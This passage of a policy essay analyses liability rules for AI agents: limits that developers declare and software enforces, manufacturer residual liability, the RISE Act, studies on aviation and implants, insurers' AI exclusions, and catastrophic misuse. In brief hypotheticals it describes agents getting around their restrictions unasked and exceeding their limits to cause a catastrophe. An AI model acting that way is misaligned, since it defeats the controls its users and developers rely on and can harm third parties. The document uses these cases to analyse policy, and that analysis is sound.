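That suggests one advantage of the rule. Buyers can see the limits even though they can't see the safeguard. A developer that knows its agent is safe can afford to declare broad limits, while a rival with a dangerous agent would lose money by copying them. Broad limits would then be evidence of safety, much as a long warranty is evidence that a car is reliable. But this requires buyers to find the limits, compare them and have some idea of what accidents cost. A hotel chain with a legal department might do this, but most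 customers probably wouldn't, especially while developers scatter their limits across help pages, usage policies and system cards.

### Keeping the limits honest

Several remedies could stop developers from declaring too little.

**Marketed use counts as inside the limits.** If a developer's documents conflict, the broadest public statement should set the limits. Suppose the manual in the example covers 30 percent of actual use but the advertisements cover 80 percent. Under this rule, the safeguard saves the developer $4,000, so it is worth adding. The developer can still keep its limits narrow, but only by advertising the agent for fewer uses, which costs it sales.

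**Liability should cover foreseeable use, at least partly.** A developer shouldn't escape liability for tasks it knows customers will give the agent. Foreseeable carelessness is a harder case, because if the developer had to pay in full whenever a customer predictably skipped a review, customers would have no reason to do reviews, and the total cost would be $6,000 again.

Sharing the loss works better here. Suppose 70 percent of users skip reviews out of habit, regardless of the law. Under the basic rule, the safeguard saves the developer only $1,500. If the developer must also pay half of the damages when users skip reviews, the safeguard saves it another $2,100, because it prevents $6,000 of harm in each unreviewed deployment. The total saving of $3,600 justifies the safeguard's $2,000 cost. A user that skips the review still faces $2,000 in expected damages, which is more than the review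 costs. Both companies therefore have a reason to take care, although the habit may take time to change.

**A regulator could set minimum limits.** For example, it could require anyone selling a purchasing agent to accept liability for ordinary orders from approved suppliers. American sales law is similar. It normally implies a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes, though sellers can often disclaim it. Minimum limits would suit agents with a single job, but a regulator would struggle to write them for a general-purpose agent and would have to revise them as agents improved.

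**A limit counts only if the software enforces it.** A developer that wants to exclude orders above $5,000 would have to make the agent refuse them. This is probably the most useful remedy because narrow limits would cost the developer sales. Customers may ignore a help page that excludes 70 percent of their work, but they will notice if the agent refuses to do it. If the agent gets around the restriction without being asked to, the developer is liable under the addition that covers such cases.

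For limits that software can't test, such as a ban on entering sensitive data, the developer should at least have to show the user a specific warning when it matters.

The tied rule should void disclaimers that nobody negotiated. If a standard contract can make the user reimburse the developer for accidents inside the limits, the rule becomes user-only liability and the total cost is $8,500. Legislators could still let large companies negotiate a different division of liability, because a buyer with its own engineers may be able to inspect the agent and ask for a lower price in return.

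Much of the rule's appeal was that a court could simply read the declared limits, and none of these remedies allows that. Courts would still have to decide what an advertisement implied or which uses were foreseeable. Enforcing the limits in software would lead to the fewest such disputes.

### Residual liability for manufacturers

In *Liability for robots II*, the economists Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a similar rule for robots, under which courts decide what counts as the user's fault. They call it "manufacturer residual liability". Operators and victims pay for accidents they negligently cause, and the manufacturer pays for all the others, even if the robot had no defect. An operator can be negligent by using a robot outside its designed range, altering its software, skipping maintenance or ignoring its alerts.

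In the warehouse example, this rule also produces the best total of $5,500. The user reviews to avoid being found negligent, and the developer adds the safeguard because it must pay for the remaining accidents. Under this rule, though, a developer can't reduce its liability just by writing a narrower manual, because a court decides whether the user was negligent.

The model behind the proposal treats safety research as a single investment that makes every copy of a robot safer. In simplified form, the manufacturer's total cost is

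*r* + *H*/*r*

where *r* is its spending on research and *H*/*r* is the expected harm that it must pay for. *H* depends on how much people use the robot, how careful they are and how large the losses are. The manufacturer keeps spending until the last dollar of research prevents one dollar of harm, which happens when *r* equals the square root of *H*. That is also the best level for society.

The model doesn't include declared limits, but they are easy to add. If the manufacturer pays for only a share *s* of the harm, it minimizes *r* + *sH*/*r* and spends the square root of *sH* on research. Limits that cover a quarter of all use would halve its research spending and raise the combined cost of research and harm by 25 percent. The exact numbers depend on a formula that Guerra and colleagues chose for convenience, but they illustrate how narrowing the limits could weaken safety research gradually,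 without the sharp threshold in the warehouse example.

Under this rule, a manufacturer of dangerous robots in a competitive market has to charge more to cover its damages, so even buyers who can't judge safety and look only at the price have a reason to choose a safer robot. Courts also don't have to decide how much research a manufacturer should have done, which Guerra and colleagues think manufacturers know much better than judges do.

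The rule would give manufacturers a strong reason to build robots that record what operators do, because proving the operator's negligence would let them avoid paying. Better records are useful, but a developer that designs its logs for this purpose might record every warning the operator dismissed and much less about its own agent's mistakes.

A larger problem is that the manufacturer pays nothing if only the operator was negligent. This doesn't matter in the model because every operator takes care. But if most real operators are careless, perhaps because nobody can supervise a machine well for hours, the manufacturer pays for only a small share of accidents and has less reason to prevent them. Narrow limits have the same effect. The model also excludes robots that work without any human control and treats all the companies that build a robot as one. It therefore offers little guidance on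 the most autonomous agents, or on how to divide a loss between the company that builds the AI model and the company that builds the agent.

### Who has control as autonomy increases?

Interface would place more responsibility on developers as their agents become more autonomous. *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) suggests the same for producers of AI systems in general, because control moves toward them.

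This correction to the tied rule is useful because declared limits don't automatically change when users' control over an agent does. A developer could sell an agent that works all night and still declare that a person must check every step. Users fully control which tasks they assign and which settings they change, but they have much less control over whether a tired employee notices one bad line in a long plan. The tied rule should therefore hold users responsible for going outside the permitted tasks and settings, and be more forgiving about lapses in supervision.

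*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) examines accidents between cars that nobody drives. If two such cars collide and each passenger loses $25,000, the accident costs $50,000 in total. Without liability, each passenger bears only their own $25,000 loss, so they take only half of the total cost into account when choosing a car or deciding how far to travel.

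Making manufacturers strictly liable to victims doesn't help. Each manufacturer pays $25,000 to the passenger in the other car and recovers the money by charging its own customers a fee per mile. But each passenger receives $25,000 for their own loss, so an accident still costs them only the $25,000 they pay through the fee. Shavell proposes that manufacturers pay the damages to the state instead. Passengers would then bear their own $25,000 loss as well as the fee, and would take the whole $50,000 into account.

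This result depends on each person being both a user and a victim. The truck driver in the warehouse doesn't own an agent that might injure somebody else, so making the developer pay him does improve safety. Shavell's argument might apply when two companies' agents negotiate with each other and both companies lose money.

Guerra and colleagues object that victims have little reason to sue if the payment goes to the state and they receive nothing. This would matter more for agents than for cars, because the harm agents do is often less visible.

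### Immunity in return for disclosure

Declaring limits could also free a developer from liability. A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), known as the RISE Act, would make AI developers immune from civil claims over errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products to serve clients. In return, a developer would have to publish three things:

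- a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations;
- the model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape the product's behavior;
- clear documentation for professionals of known limitations, ways the product fails and suitable areas of use.

The developer could redact trade secrets from the specification only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new kind of failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity for later harm that the delay caused. The immunity wouldn't cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or use of the AI outside of professional services.

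The bill's sponsor, Wyoming Republican Cynthia Lummis, denies that this is blanket immunity. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), she argues that disclosure would let professionals make informed choices about AI tools, and that professionals should remain responsible for their advice. According to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, the bill hadn't left committee.

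On liability, the RISE Act is almost the reverse of the tied rule. Its definition of an "error" includes a product's failure at a task it "expressly or implicitly represents itself as capable of performing". The developer would therefore be immune from liability when its product fails inside its declared limits, whereas the tied rule would make the developer pay.

Whether this would make products safer depends on how much buyers can learn from the documents. Suppose a law firm has the same costs and risks as the warehouse. If the firm can't tell from the disclosures whether an agent has the safeguard, it is in the same position as under user-only liability, and the total cost is $8,500. If it can tell, it will pay $2,000 more for an agent with the safeguard, because the safeguard saves it $5,000 in expected damages. The total then falls to $5,500, without any developer liability.

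The bill's focus on professionals makes some sense because they are the buyers most likely to read such documents. But it requires a model card to be only as rigorous as those of industry peers, so if every developer publishes vague cards, those cards will probably meet the standard. A client may also receive no compensation. If a careful doctor relies on an AI tool that fails in an undetectable way, for example, the doctor wasn't negligent and the developer is immune.

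The disclosure requirements would be valuable even without the immunity. A rule that ties liability to declared limits needs a public and current statement of each product's limits. The 30-day deadline is a sensible starting point, but developers should have to act faster when they learn of a failure that could injure people.

### Did cutting liability make flying safer?

These models assume that companies and users respond to liability. In one of the clearest tests, small-aircraft accidents fell after Congress reduced the manufacturers' liability.

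The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most product liability claims against makers of planes with fewer than 20 seats once a plane was 18 years old. Manufacturers had complained of heavy litigation over aircraft sold decades earlier. The limit immediately applied to about 65 percent of the small planes in use.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) compared planes on either side of the 18-year age limit in a sample of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. A manufacturer can do little to change a plane's design when the plane turns 18, so any sudden change at that age should come from owners and pilots, who could no longer expect the manufacturer to compensate them or their families.

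After liability for the planes ended, owners flew them less often, and less often at night. Pilots also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. The study's published version linked the end of liability to a fall of about 13.6 percent in the probability of an accident, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Part of that fall came from flying less, so the risk per hour of flight didn't necessarily fall by 13.6 percent.

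This is good evidence that users take more care when they bear more of the loss, and it supports holding them responsible for breaking an agent's limits. It doesn't show that developers build safer products when they are immune from liability, because the study was designed to hold the manufacturers' safety work constant. A manufacturer that expected immunity might have designed a less safe plane.

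Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to be careful, since they may die in the crash. The hotel's purchasing manager doesn't face a similar risk, because guests are the ones who walk barefoot on the bathroom floor. Congress also kept liability for injuries to people who weren't aboard, as AVweb's *GARA* notes, and they are the people most like the burned guest. The act makes another exception for cases in which a manufacturer had knowingly misled regulators.

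### Does liability stop useful products?

Liability can also discourage companies from making or supplying a product at all. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies medical implants after Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Many of Vitek's patients had suffered serious problems, and because Vitek couldn't pay, they sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied one of the materials. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants.

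Suppliers then began to withdraw from the whole implant market, including from makers of devices that had caused no trouble. Patenting of other implants fell by 36 percent compared with other medical devices. The decline was smaller for foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making an implant from liability, and patenting began to recover four or five years later.

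The parallel with AI is fairly close. A start-up that builds a medical agent on another company's model resembles Vitek, and the model's developer resembles DuPont. If the start-up goes bankrupt, its victims will look for someone else who can pay, and the model's developer may respond by refusing to serve medical start-ups. However, DuPont supplied a general-purpose material and earned little from implants. Model developers earn a great deal from agents and can change how their models behave, so they are more likely to abandon a few risky fields than the whole market.

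Tying liability to declared limits might help here if the model's developer and the agent's builder each declared their own. A developer that offered its model only for general office work wouldn't automatically be liable when a start-up used it to adjust insulin doses. But to keep that protection, the developer should have to enforce its limit, or at least stop selling to medical start-ups once it knew what they were doing.

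The implant study measured patents and new devices, not injuries, so some of the lost products may have been dangerous. Galasso and Luo also describe two earlier studies with opposite results. Large American companies that spent more on liability insurance in the 1980s did more research, and medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. Liability seems to encourage research when companies can respond by making products safer, and to discourage it when a supplier faces large, unpredictable claims over a small part of its business.

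In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo found that medical device firms, including those that hadn't been sued, introduced fewer new products in categories that had attracted lawsuits, but their patenting didn't slow. Companies may have kept inventing but become more selective about what they sold, which could be good or bad for patients.

CT scanners provide more direct evidence on safety features. In late 2009, the press reported that some scanners had exposed patients to far too much radiation. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, by Galasso and Luo, finds that manufacturers then developed more technology to reduce radiation. Their *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* adds that this work increased relative to work on other features, such as image quality. Greater awareness of the risk, rather than a change in liability, caused the increase.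 This supports the idea behind the RISE Act's disclosure rules, that developers invest in safety when buyers can see danger. But the scanner makers were responding to reports of actual accidents, which are harder to ignore than a model card.

None of these studies directly tests whether greater liability leads makers to injure fewer people, and none involves limits that companies declare for themselves. The case for tying liability to declared limits therefore rests mainly on economic reasoning. There is reasonable evidence that users respond to liability, but less evidence about how developers would.

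### Can insurance keep the incentives?

Most companies would insure against the damages they might owe, which could remove the incentive the tied rule is meant to create. In the warehouse example, the developer expects to pay $2,000 in damages with the safeguard and $7,000 without it. If an insurer covers those damages and charges every developer the same premium, the developer saves nothing by spending $2,000 on the safeguard.

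An insurer can restore the incentive by inspecting the agent and reducing the premium by more than $2,000 if the safeguard is there. Or it can set a deductible, which is the first part of each claim that the developer must pay. The safeguard prevents an accident in 5 percent of deployments, so a deductible above $40,000 makes it worth adding. A deductible is cheaper to administer because the insurer doesn't have to understand the software, but a start-up may be unable to pay it.

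Testable limits would help insurers set prices. An insurer could charge one price to cover reviewed orders below $5,000 and another to cover larger, unreviewed orders, much as car insurers price by mileage. But without a record of claims, insurers may charge too much, copy each other's prices or refuse to insure the risk.

### The AI exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Many American insurers have chosen to exclude AI risks. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of management and professional liability policy. In January 2026, ISO, which writes standard forms that many American insurers use, made three exclusions available for ordinary business liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes what they remove:

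| Form | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under coverage for products and completed work |

If the hotel's policy includes CG 40 47, its insurer could refuse to pay for the guest's burns because a generative AI agent ordered the acid, whether or not the agent had stayed inside its limits. CG 35 08 could have a similar effect on the developer's coverage.

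*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use these forms or their own versions by April 2026. A review of state filings found 2,369 AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. Those records don't show how many businesses have lost coverage. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, told Jergler in July that insurers were still deciding what to exclude.

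In August, no insurer in the regular, state-regulated market offered a replacement for the lost coverage, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Some specialist policies have appeared since. In November, Cowbell launched one that covers small and medium-sized businesses for agent risks outside their standard policies (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Some British insurers have started to cover AI explicitly, while American ones concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. For instance, the insurer CFC added AI coverage to its intellectual property policy in September (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*), though that coverage wouldn't help someone with burns.

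One benefit of exclusions is that a hotel chain has a strong reason to keep to the limits if it must pay for its agent's accidents itself. But a family guesthouse may be unable to pay, and its injured guest would then depend on the developer for compensation. Compulsory insurance makes Britain's system for automated cars work, but it would be premature for agents unless insurers were willing to sell enough of it.

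### Losses too large to pay

A developer's inability to pay can weaken its incentives even for ordinary accidents. If the warehouse agent's developer is a start-up with $30,000 and no insurance, an accident can cost it no more than $30,000. The safeguard then saves the developer 5 percent of $30,000, or $1,500, so the developer leaves it out even if the agent's declared limits cover every possible use. The developer needs at least $40,000 for the rule to work, the same as the minimum deductible.

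The basic rule would also give developers no reason to make their agents refuse requests to help cause a catastrophe. A developer will never declare its agent fit for attacking a power grid or designing a pathogen. If a user deliberately uses the agent for either, the harm falls outside the declared limits and the user is liable, even though a criminal or a small group could pay for almost none of it.

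The rule therefore needs an exception for misuse that could do catastrophic damage. A developer should remain liable if it could foresee the misuse and left out safeguards that were worth their cost, even if its policies clearly banned that misuse. If an agent exceeds its limits without being asked to and causes a catastrophe, the developer is fully liable but probably bankrupt. Weil's punitive damages for near misses would help only if the agent had exceeded its limits before and done little harm. Otherwise a regulator would have to check the safeguards before release.
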